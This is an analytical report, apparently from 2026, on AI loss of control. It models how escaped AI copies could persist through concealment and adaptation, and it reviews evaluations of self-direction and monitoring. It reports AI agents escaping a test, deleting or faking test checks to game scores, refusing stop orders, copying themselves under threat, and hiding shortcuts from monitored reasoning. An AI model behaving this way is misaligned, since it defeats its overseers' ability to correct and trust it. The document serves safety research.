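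The third step is an empirical claim, and most of the argument depends on it. The fourth step follows only if the third stays true. If copies of an AI system spread faster than people removed them, but defenders caught up after a month, that month would have been damaging but the error would still have been reversible.

### What each capability contributes

An AI system may be able to direct itself and conceal its activity but not take and hold infrastructure. Such a system can do damage before anyone notices, and may do so repeatedly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff spotted an escape and cleaned up the compromised system, but the agents broke out again two days later. Staff had not switched off the agents, but they still could, and OpenAI eventually did.

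If a self-directed AI controls infrastructure but has been detected, infrastructure owners can warn one another, fix weaknesses and ask governments for help. They may still fail to regain control if the system is good enough at keeping it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) grades self-replication in a similar way. It lists uncontrolled spread and excessive use of resources first, and treats an agent that also hides its replication or persists without authorisation as more serious.

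Self-direction is different because none of the four steps mentions it. All four could hold for self-copying agents that a criminal had deliberately launched, so errors could stop being reversible before any AI system crossed the combined threshold. In that case, defenders would at least have a person to arrest or bargain with, and the criminal's orders would give them some idea of what the copies would do next. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control, calls an AI agent outside human control a "fundamentally novel category of threat actor", while warning against attributing human intentions to it. Self-direction mainly adds more opportunities for a takeover to begin, because nobody has to decide to release the agent. Any sufficiently capable agent with enough access might start one, including one that a careful company is using for routine work.

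### When a population of copies grows

A simple model of births and removals makes the third step exact. It is an illustration, and its rates are assumptions rather than measurements of how fast real agents replicate. Each copy makes b new copies a day, and defenders remove each copy at a rate of d a day, so that a copy survives for 1/d days on average. Starting from N(0) copies, the expected number after t days is

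N(t) = N(0)e^((b−d)t).

The population grows if b is larger than d and shrinks if b is smaller. The reproduction number, the average number of new copies one copy makes before defenders remove it, is b/d, so its critical value is one.

If the population would double every three days without removals, b is ln 2 divided by 3, or 0.231 per day, and the break-even survival time is 1/0.231, or 4.3 days.

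| Mean survival of a copy | Reproduction number | What happens to the population |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.69 | Halves about every 6.8 days |
| 4.3 days | 1 | Stays level on average |
| 10 days | 2.3 | Doubles about every 5.3 days |

More generally, to keep the population from shrinking, copies have to survive on average about 1.44 times as long as the population would take to double unhindered. A slow-growing system can therefore be as dangerous as a fast one if it hides better. If its population took a month to double, its copies would need to survive for only about 43 days to maintain their numbers.

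Survival time includes the time defenders take to notice a copy and the time they take to remove it. If removal takes one day, the copies in the table die out when noticing takes two days and spread when it takes nine. An AI system could therefore cross the line without improving if a company cut its security staff.

The formula gives averages, but chance matters a lot while there are few copies. Let q be the probability that a single copy and all its descendants eventually die out. The copy is either removed before it copies itself, with probability d/(b+d), or copies itself first, with probability b/(b+d). If it copies itself, both resulting lines must die out, so q = d/(b+d) + q² × b/(b+d). When b is larger than d, the solution is q = d/b, which is about 43% with ten-day survival. An escaped copy's line would therefore often die out on its own even with a reproduction number of 2.3, so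 one failed escape is weak evidence that the next would fail. If ten copies escaped independently, the chance that all ten lines would die out is about 0.02%.

A reproduction number below one doesn't bring immediate safety either. A thousand copies with three-day survival would take nearly ten weeks to fall to an average of one.

### What the model leaves out

The model has no limit on the number of machines, so at ten-day survival it predicts an absurd 69 doublings in a year. If only 10,000 machines could run the system, and copying slowed in proportion as they filled up, the population would level off at about 5,700 copies. Defenders would remove about 570 copies a day without shrinking the population, as long as each cleaned machine could be taken again. If owners fixed the weakness whenever they removed a copy, the pool of available machines would shrink and the population would eventually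 collapse, unless the system found new weaknesses.

Defenders also improve. A larger population is easier to detect, and defenders may learn from each copy they catch how to find the rest. They can use AI too. *The Hugging Face Incident* notes that Hugging Face used an open-weight model to work out what was going on. A reproduction number of 2.3 in the first week might therefore fall below one by the fourth.

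Adaptation works in the other direction. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, compares safeguards to antibiotics, which can clear susceptible bacteria while resistant strains survive and cause later infections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 990 of 1,000 copies survive for three days on average. The other ten last ten days because of a difference that their descendants inherit. The total falls to about 260 in less than three weeks, and defenders think they are winning. By the end of the fifth week the total is back at 1,000, and nearly all the copies are the hardier kind.

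Cadotte also shows that a population can grow even when its reproduction number is below one, if new members keep arriving from outside. Suppose a company's authorised agents occasionally start copies outside the authorised environment. If copies survive for three days and the agents start one stray copy a day, the number outside levels off at about ten. If the company keeps expanding its authorised agents and the strays increase in proportion, the number outside grows without limit, although every line of copies dies out. In another of Cadotte's examples, two lines that would each decline alone grow together because each raises the other's reproduction rate.

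Cooperation among agents could change the threshold. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses a model much like the one above, in which a population grows when additions outpace losses, but lets agents share discoveries. In its worked example, the population breaks even when 20% of attempts to add new agents succeed. A group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, so it would shrink. Each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%, so the population breaks even at about 463 agents and grows above that number, even though no single agent has become more capable.

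That figure is very sensitive to the assumed benefit of cooperation. If each doubling cut the chance of failure by 4.7%, the break-even point would be about 86 agents. Crawley and Tanaka present a toy theory and do not claim that current populations are near break-even. They also give a more practical warning about testing. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16.

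Finally, the model is based on the number of copies, but an AI system can cause some kinds of harm without copying itself. For example, a single system with the right access could corrupt a payment system or tamper with the training of its successor.

### Gradual erosion and interacting capabilities

Many researchers doubt that control would be lost at a particular point. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect the loss to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social life, the economy and decision-making. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026) placed three recent incidents at Level 2 of their scale, treating them as early signs on a continuum. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, each with its own path to harm.

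The most developed version of this view is "accumulative" loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with "decisive" loss, an overt and quick takeover. In accumulative loss, threats and vulnerabilities caused by AI build up over time until something triggers the loss of control. If that is right, most of the important developments happen long before any threshold is crossed, and a policy that takes effect only at the crossing misses the years in which people could still have acted easily.

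The best reply is that gradual causes can have an abrupt effect. In the simple model, a stray copy with a reproduction number of 0.9 leaves an average of ten copies in total, counting itself. At 0.99 it leaves 100, and at one or above the average has no limit. A small change in the AI system can be enough to raise the number from 0.99 to 1.01, and a population that was certain to die out may then last indefinitely. The accumulative account also includes a trigger point, so the disagreement is more about what leads up to the break than about whether there is one.

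This reply works only for active loss of control. Passive loss of control involves no copies to remove and has no equivalent of a reproduction number, so it could happen without any AI system crossing the combined threshold.

Stix and colleagues suggest an earlier threshold, a "state of vulnerability" in which advanced AI systems have, or could independently acquire, enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a plain malfunction, so society would remain vulnerable even if researchers solved misalignment. On this view, the important change comes when organisations grant the access, before AI systems take control of infrastructure. This supports tracking access and permissions as well as capabilities, and it is compatible with a sharper change when the systems take control.

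A related objection is that capabilities interact too much for a single line to exist. Bengio and colleagues write that a system would have to combine several capabilities, in sequence and over long periods, in real-world environments. Chin draws on the theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in a complex system interact to cause a catastrophe even though every part seems to be working. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applied this label to the July incident. If accidents arise from interactions, passing a separate test for each capability guarantees very little.

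The objection rules out defining the stage by a list of minimum scores. It is weaker against a threshold based on the capabilities' combined effect, since very good concealment with slow copying can produce the same reproduction number as poor concealment with fast copying. But this number also depends on the AI system's environment, the defenders it faces, and how many other copies it can cooperate with. A developer therefore cannot determine it by testing the model alone, and the same model might be above the threshold on one network and below it on another.

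### AI systems that never leave

An AI system inside its developer's data centre already has its weights, suitable hardware and power that somebody else pays for, so it may not need to escape. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* makes this distinction central, sorting possible catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* treats sabotage as a major danger from systems well short of superintelligence. A system that people trusted to do research could commit sabotage using the access they had given it.

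Such a system might have reasons to take more than its share of the machines. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that companies train models to solve problems very aggressively, by whatever means they can find, and extra computing power helps with almost any problem. Regulation may also miss such a system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Control Failure* warns that rules tied to a model's "deployment" or "release" do not adequately cover harm from models that a company uses internally.

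One answer is that the combined threshold already covers this case, because it includes taking and keeping control of the infrastructure a system runs on. The developer could also switch off its own machines once somebody noticed the problem, so a system that stays on those machines has to rely far more on concealment than an escaped system would.

That assumes the developer would be willing to. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the companion website to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. It says that when companies saw models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident. Such reluctance differs from losing the ability to shut a system down, but the delay could be just as useful to the system.

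The insider objection defeats the view that escape marks the start of the new stage, because a company that watches only for escape could miss the more damaging event. The objection also limits the growth model, since an insider's influence doesn't have to increase with the number of its copies. An insider's errors become irreversible when their effects outlast its shutdown, for example if the company deploys a successor that has been tampered with. Investigators would have to check everything the system had worked on and establish when the trouble began.

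### Weak copies and human labour

Even people who write scenarios about rogue replication do not always expect the first replicators to matter much. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares several such scenarios to plan another, in which uncontrolled replication begins in mid-2026 with AIs that are "too dumb" to be a major threat, and a much stronger system escapes in October 2027. The dates are fictional, but the assumption about early replicators is reasonable. Escaped copies would have to find their own computing power, while companies and states would have vastly more of it. The more work the copies did, and the more computing power they bought, the easier they would be to detect and cut off.

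The growth model partly addresses this question, because a population of copies only has to replace its losses to persist, even if it is weaker than a state. The 5,700 copies in the earlier example might achieve nothing important and still be impossible to clear at a reasonable cost. They could become more dangerous later by switching to better open-weight models as developers released them, or by cooperating in larger numbers. Crawley and Tanaka report a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a swarm of agents could take over internet infrastructure through persistent botnets (networks of hijacked machines).

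So the weak-replicator objection is right about severity. The four-step argument shows at most that errors would become irreversible, and irreversible errors can still be minor. Showing that crossing the threshold would also be catastrophic requires a further argument about what the copies could do with the machines they controlled.

An AI system that seized infrastructure would also be limited by its dependence on physical work. Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and power grids need repair crews. Software can misdirect this work, but for now people do most of it. If they stopped, the system would eventually lose the infrastructure. The Foundation for American Innovation's point about pulling the plug also applies, because people can physically reach any machine that holds the system's weights if they know which machine it is.

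Concealment weakens this objection considerably. While nobody knows about the AI, engineers will go on maintaining the machines it uses, because other people use them too. Once people discover it, they could withdraw power and labour, but if copies were spread across ordinary commercial data centres, this would also cut off the hospitals and banks that depended on them. Because the AI needs human labour, regaining control would probably not be impossible, but it may be extremely costly, which the 2026 definition also counts as loss of control. The objection would also weaken if robots took over more of the maintenance.

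### Whether ordinary security would cope

The broadest challenge comes from people who expect existing methods to work. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for the view that AI is a "normal technology", make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They write mainly about people misusing AI, but their historical examples are directly relevant to self-spreading software. Computer worms once caused billions of dollars in damage. Society responded by rewarding people who reported vulnerabilities, improving browsers and operating systems, automating software testing and installing fixes more reliably, without having to restrict access to computers.

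Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about automated tools for finding software vulnerabilities, which have been "superhuman" for years. Anyone could download these tools, but they mostly helped defenders, who had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore favour resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm wherever it comes from. Keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands relies on a single chokepoint, which they think open-weight models will bypass within months.

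Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, takes a similar view of the July incident. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she argues that "very basic engineering practices" could have prevented it, and that talk of autonomy or intent helps OpenAI avoid responsibility. She may well be right about prevention, but by her account a leading developer neglected those practices, and the first step of the argument requires only that people sometimes fail to notice.

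The worm comparison is the sceptics' best evidence, but past success against worms is a poor guide to how long a concealed and adaptive AI system would survive. Defenders could study a worm and release a lasting fix because the worm did not search for another way in, whereas an AI system might. Worms that caused billions of dollars in damage also spread fast enough to be easy to notice, while defenders would first have to find a concealed AI system. These differences do not show that defence would fail, since defenders will have capable AI systems too.

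Kapoor and Narayanan concede that computer worms briefly upended the balance between attackers and defenders, that AI might do so again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. They also doubt that the US federal government is good at the patient policymaking that resilience requires. Their forecast therefore depends on investment that governments have mostly not yet made.

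In terms of the growth model, they predict that good defences will keep the reproduction number below one. This prediction could fail on some networks without the average showing it. Suppose defenders remove copies after two days on 90% of machines, but after 20 days on the other 10%. Mean survival across all the machines is 3.8 days, below the break-even point of 4.3. But if copies on the poorly defended machines spread mainly among those machines, and still double every three days before removals, their reproduction number is 4.6. The population would grow on the networks of the schools and hospitals while the figures for the whole internet looked reassuring.

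## Testing for self-direction

To estimate how often a self-directed AI system might start a population of copies, testers need to know how likely a model is to pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Tests of autonomy do not measure this. An agent that worked for days on an assigned task would score well on them even if it never chose an aim of its own. An agent that tried to copy itself on its own initiative would score badly if it got the server's address wrong.

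An autonomy test gives an agent a task and measures how far it gets. A self-direction test also has to leave the agent free to do something else. Both results matter, because an agent's propensity for self-direction determines how often it starts something nobody approved, and its autonomy determines how far it gets before a mistake stops it.

### How the time horizon works

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a human expert needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

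1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose success a computer can check.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It runs the AI agent six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
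5. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon.

The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k),

where t is the human time, H is the horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is four hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long the agent can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

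Horizons grew quickly in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR updated its measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In METR's original data, published in March 2025, it doubled around every seven months.

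### Trouble at the top of the scale

The highest values are the least certain. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only five of them. When an agent solves nearly every task, there are also few failures to use in estimating the 50% point. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR later labeled any measurement above 16 hours with that suite unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not set an upper bound on the model's capabilities. The November update added much longer tasks.

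The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could become 17 hours or 92.

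Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A fast doubling time in one part of the scale may therefore reflect a range where difficulty rises slowly.

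The choice of tasks limits the measure, and longer tasks alone would not fix this. A task that a computer can score comes with a clear aim, but an agent that chose its own aims would often have no clear sign of whether it was succeeding. METR has begun to test judgement separately by asking models to design new evaluations for AI systems. Its staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

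Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data on work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Another of Naam's comparisons implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

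Some of that gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled as written, but it is too large to ignore. The relevant figure depends on the stage of an AI takeover. Installing a model on a new machine is like a benchmark task, because the model either runs or doesn't. Staying unnoticed for weeks is much more like office work, because the agent gets no reliable signal that it is succeeding.

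### What a 50% horizon leaves out

A long unaided operation needs a success rate far above 50%. On the curve above, with k still at 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to 10 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to 24 minutes. These figures are illustrative. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

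If an operation had ten stages in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, it would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. A single agent would therefore be very unlikely to complete it, but if 1,000 agents each made one independent attempt, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 62%. The roughly 999 failures would give defenders a great deal of warning if somebody noticed them.

A 50% success rate can combine tasks an agent always completes with tasks it always fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent's average success rate therefore might not show that it can reliably complete one step of a takeover but consistently fails at the next.

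### Two routes to unapproved action

Researchers mainly consider two ways an agent with an ordinary task might come to do something nobody approved. One is by adopting instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with another goal. More computing power and staying switched on would help with almost any task, so in theory sufficiently capable agents would tend to seek both, whatever people had asked them to do.

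The other is gaming a score, also called specification gaming or reward hacking, in which an agent raises the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. For example, a coding agent told to make its program pass a test might delete the test.

These routes lead to different risks. An agent that wants computing power for instrumental reasons has an incentive to keep it after finishing a task, because it would help with the next one. Score gaming usually ends when the score is high enough. But an agent that could raise its score by using somebody else's machines might still take them, even if it had no interest in keeping them.

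When an agent does something unapproved, the aim may have come from the prompt, from the reward used in training or from neither. Testers can check the prompt by removing the suspect sentence and running the test again. The reward is harder to check because outsiders cannot retrain the model, but they can hide the score from the agent and see whether the behaviour stops. An aim counts as coming from the model if neither the prompt nor a score explains it, although all of a model's tendencies come from its training in some sense.

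An agent that copies itself to avoid a shutdown threatened in its prompt still counts as self-directed, because the threat gives it a reason to copy itself but not approval to do so. However, the rate of such copying applies only to agents that receive such threats.

### The SysAdmin study

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether models seek power when nobody tells them to. It defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task needs. Each model administered an isolated Linux computer under instructions that set out its permissions. It received ten maintenance, configuration and security tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns for each, and could see its test results as it went.

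Every task could be completed honestly, but a power-seeking approach seemed to offer an advantage. For example, a model asked to create a read-only account for an auditor could create only that account, or it could also grant itself full administrator rights without a password.

Azarm and colleagues tested seven models with and without a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. They also varied whether the prompt said that people would review the model's work for shortcuts. Each model did ten runs of ten tasks in each of the four resulting conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the models' commands and stated reasoning for five kinds of power-seeking: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying the environment and concealment.

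The judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%. Two human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, lowering the rate to 1.43%. For two behaviours that Azarm and colleagues recorded separately, the table shows the judge's average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, not the percentage of tasks.

| Model | Power-seeking, corrected | Score gaming | Resisting an order to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.022 | 0.713 |
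| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.027 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.084 | 0.340 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.018 | 0.295 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0.005 | 0 |

As a positive control, the team explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to gain privileges, expand its role and persist despite orders to terminate. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs. This shows that the judge could recognise blatant power-seeking, but it is little evidence of how well it would recognise subtle cases, and in this test Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge.

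The estimate of missed cases is less certain than the corrected figures suggest. The reviewers checked 51 of the tasks the judge had passed as harmless, then some more, and agreed with the judge every time. Azarm and colleagues then assumed the judge was right about all 2,749 tasks it had passed. Agreement on 51 tasks alone would still allow a miss rate of up to about 5.7%, or about 157 missed cases, compared with 40 confirmed ones. The extra checks lower that limit by an unknown amount.

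### Where the aims came from

Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for nearly half of the flagged tasks, and much of its apparent power-seeking was confusion. The prompt listed the names of upcoming tasks, and the model treated the list as permission to start on them, guessing what they involved. In one run it finished summarising a log, then invented a data-processing project, installed two tools and began writing a script. Nobody had assigned the project, so this behaviour literally meets the definition of self-direction. But the model gained nothing by it, and Azarm and colleagues attribute such behaviour to hallucination. A test that only counts unrequested actions cannot distinguish such errors from power-seeking.

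Opus 4.6's self-preservation came largely from the prompt. When its pass rate fell to 69%, it proposed fixing earlier tasks to get above 70%, and it proposed this much more often when the prompt threatened termination. It was open about what it was doing and never gained extra privileges. Few employers would object if a human administrator responded to a poor review by fixing old mistakes.

The two GPT-5 models gamed their scores most. After 15 turns of trouble with a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the test script. GPT-5 mini, unable to build a program, made a fake one that gave the answers the test expected. The reward probably led them to do this, since a visible score explains the behavior and a wish for power does not. Grok 4 Fast mostly avoided such tricks by giving up on hard tasks after four or five turns, but it completed at most 43% of its tasks.

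Some models also refused an order to stop. Partway through some tasks, the team sent a security alert telling the model to abandon its work. The alert included an authentication code that the original prompt had mentioned. Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, on the grounds that they came as user messages and that an attacker might have stolen the code. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and requested a signed message, which the system could not provide. The team sent Claude models the alerts as user messages because it could not send them a system message in the middle of a conversation.

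A cautious administrator might well distrust a shutdown order from an unverified source, so a model's refusal to obey one is weak evidence that it wants to keep running. The refusal is still a serious problem for whoever has to stop the model. Before treating a refusal as evidence of self-direction, testers should send the order through a channel that the model has already accepted as genuine.

Power-seeking was more common on long tasks. Models showed it on 8.7% of tasks that took them 16 to 20 turns, but on only 1.0% of those they finished within five. Gemini's confusion may explain part of this difference. Azarm and colleagues suggest that tasks lasting days or weeks might give instrumental goals more time to emerge. If so, the low rates in SysAdmin could understate the risk from agents that work for a week at a time. All seven models tested are also now several releases behind the best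 ones.

### Copying under pressure

*Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a 2025 study by Boxuan Zhang and colleagues, tested 21 models in simulated production systems where an agent could copy itself. It put the models under operational pressure, in some cases by having them balance the load on a service and in others by threatening them with termination. More than half of the models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

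That figure is a share of models, whereas SysAdmin's 1.43% is a share of tasks, so the two are not directly comparable. A model counted towards the half if its risk score exceeded 0.5. The score combined how often an agent made more copies than it needed with how many extra copies it made.

The set-up gave the agents most of their reason to copy themselves. Engineers often add copies of an overloaded service, so an agent that adds too many may be careless or bad at estimating demand. Keeping the extra copies after demand fell, or hiding them, would be more like self-direction. Copying to survive a threatened termination is stronger evidence than copying under load, because no workload requires it, but here too the threat came from the prompt and the means came from the environment. The study shows that many models did not reliably limit their own copying when it was available and useful,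 but not how often they would look for a way to copy themselves if nobody had provided one.

### Whether contrived tests create what they find

Critics of such experiments object that giving a model a threat, a way to escape it and little else to do is close to telling it to escape. A model trained on many stories about machines resisting shutdown may only be continuing one. Researchers can also try many scenarios and publish the one in which the model misbehaves.

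SysAdmin allows a partial check because it included a condition with neither a threat nor a notice about reviews. The judge flagged 2.00% of tasks in that condition, 1.00% with the threat alone, and 2.14% in each condition with the notice. With 700 tasks per condition, the lower rate under threat could easily be chance. The results show no sign that the threat caused the power-seeking overall, though it did change how some models behaved. Under threat, Opus 4.6 talked more about avoiding termination, and Grok 4 refused the security alert twice as often.

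Behaviour in tests designed for other purposes is better evidence against the objection. METR's time-horizon runs are meant to measure ability, but agents cheat often enough that METR screens every batch with software and then with human reviewers. The agents that escaped from OpenAI in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking skill that was not designed to tempt them to escape.

So AI agents do take unapproved actions in situations that no one staged. But most of the unprompted cases in these tests look like score gaming or confusion, and few look like a sustained attempt to gain power. The critics are right that the rate of a behavior in a staged test does not show how often it happens in everyday use. Staged tests are still useful because real agents sometimes face shutdown, and it helps to know what they would do.

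To estimate a real-world rate from a staged test, testers also need to know how often the staged situation arises in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes unapproved copies in half of all runs when it faces termination and has the tools to copy itself, and that one deployment in 10,000 meets both conditions. The overall rate would be one in 20,000, which would still mean 50 cases in a million deployments. A low rate in tests may also understate the risk, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use.

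### What would count as evidence

A case is evidence of self-direction only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The complete record of prompts, files and messages contains nothing that sets, suggests or approves the aim.
- The action goes beyond what the task needed, judged against limits that the testers wrote down before the run.
- The agent had clear information about those limits, and the record rules out confusion or a misread instruction.
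- A person has read the full record, rather than relying on an AI judge's score.

The evidence is stronger if:

- The behaviour continues when testers remove any threat and hide the score.
- The agent pursues the aim over many steps and finds another way when something blocks it.
- It accepts a cost, such as a lower score or a slower result on its assigned task.
- It carries on after the task has ended, or after an order to stop that it has recognised as genuine.
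- The same aim reappears when testers reword the prompt or change the setting, and in ordinary use where nobody was testing for it.

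## Judging whether an AI system could act unnoticed

Tests of self-direction can only record what somebody notices, so their results depend on how well the AI system conceals its actions. Whether an action is concealed depends on who is watching. A monitor that reads only an agent's messages may miss an extra server that the accounts department sees on the next bill. The claim that a system "can act undetected" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who was watching, what they could see and how long they watched.

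METR (2026) reported that a researcher standing in for an AI agent at Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. According to METR, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. An AI agent's equivalent of those notes is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, which companies can record and read.

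Assessing concealment requires answering three questions: whether the model recognises tests, whether it withholds or misstates what it did, and whether its overseers would have caught it. The answer to one does not determine the others. A model that never recognises tests and reports everything honestly will still go unnoticed if nobody reads its reports. Recognising every test also doesn't mean that a model behaves differently outside them.

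### Whether the model recognises a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of runs when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will observe a rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the true figure. If it recognises all of them, they will observe no misbehaviour, whatever the true rate is.

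The simplest way to measure how often a model recognizes a test is to count the runs in which it writes that it might be in one. Anthropic reports such remarks in some of its simulated deployments on its Alignment Science Blog. It chose its main case studies from runs without them, but concedes that this is "far from enough to confidently rule out subtler forms" of recognition. The count is only a lower bound, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. If a model mentions a test in 10% of runs, but does so in only half of the runs where it suspects one, the true rate is 20%. Testers usually can't tell what that share is.

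A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts the result only if it changes the model's behaviour, so testers can make some tests more realistic than others and compare how the model acts in each. They can also rebuild tests from records of real work. Even then, a model might do well because its training taught it to game the published alignment benchmarks, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has done this. Such a model could give the right answers without suspecting a test.

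Both Anthropic and its reviewers treat the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested as unsolved. In March, METR (2026) warned that such recognition might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers later models, lists as a limitation that recognition "may be more prevalent than we believe".

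### Whether it withholds or misstates what it did

The best recent measurement of withholding came from a training error at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts) to the model's chain of thought. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

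Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from that report. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

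On these figures, a watcher who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned could have badly misjudged the trend. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and left out 11. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features of the solutions suggest, there were 126 at the end, of which the model mentioned 80 and left out 46. The watcher would have seen shortcuts fall by a tenth, when the total had risen and the number left out had roughly quadrupled.

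This could have happened without the model intending to deceive anyone, because the penalty favoured versions of the model that did not mention their shortcuts, and training reinforced that behaviour. The effect on monitoring is the same either way. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. They also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

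Anthropic's models have faced similar pressure. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, has a heading about exposing the models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". The Google run does not show how large the effect was at Anthropic, because that depends on what the graders rewarded and for how long. It does mean that a company that relies on reading the chain of thought has to keep a record of how it treated the chain of thought in training.

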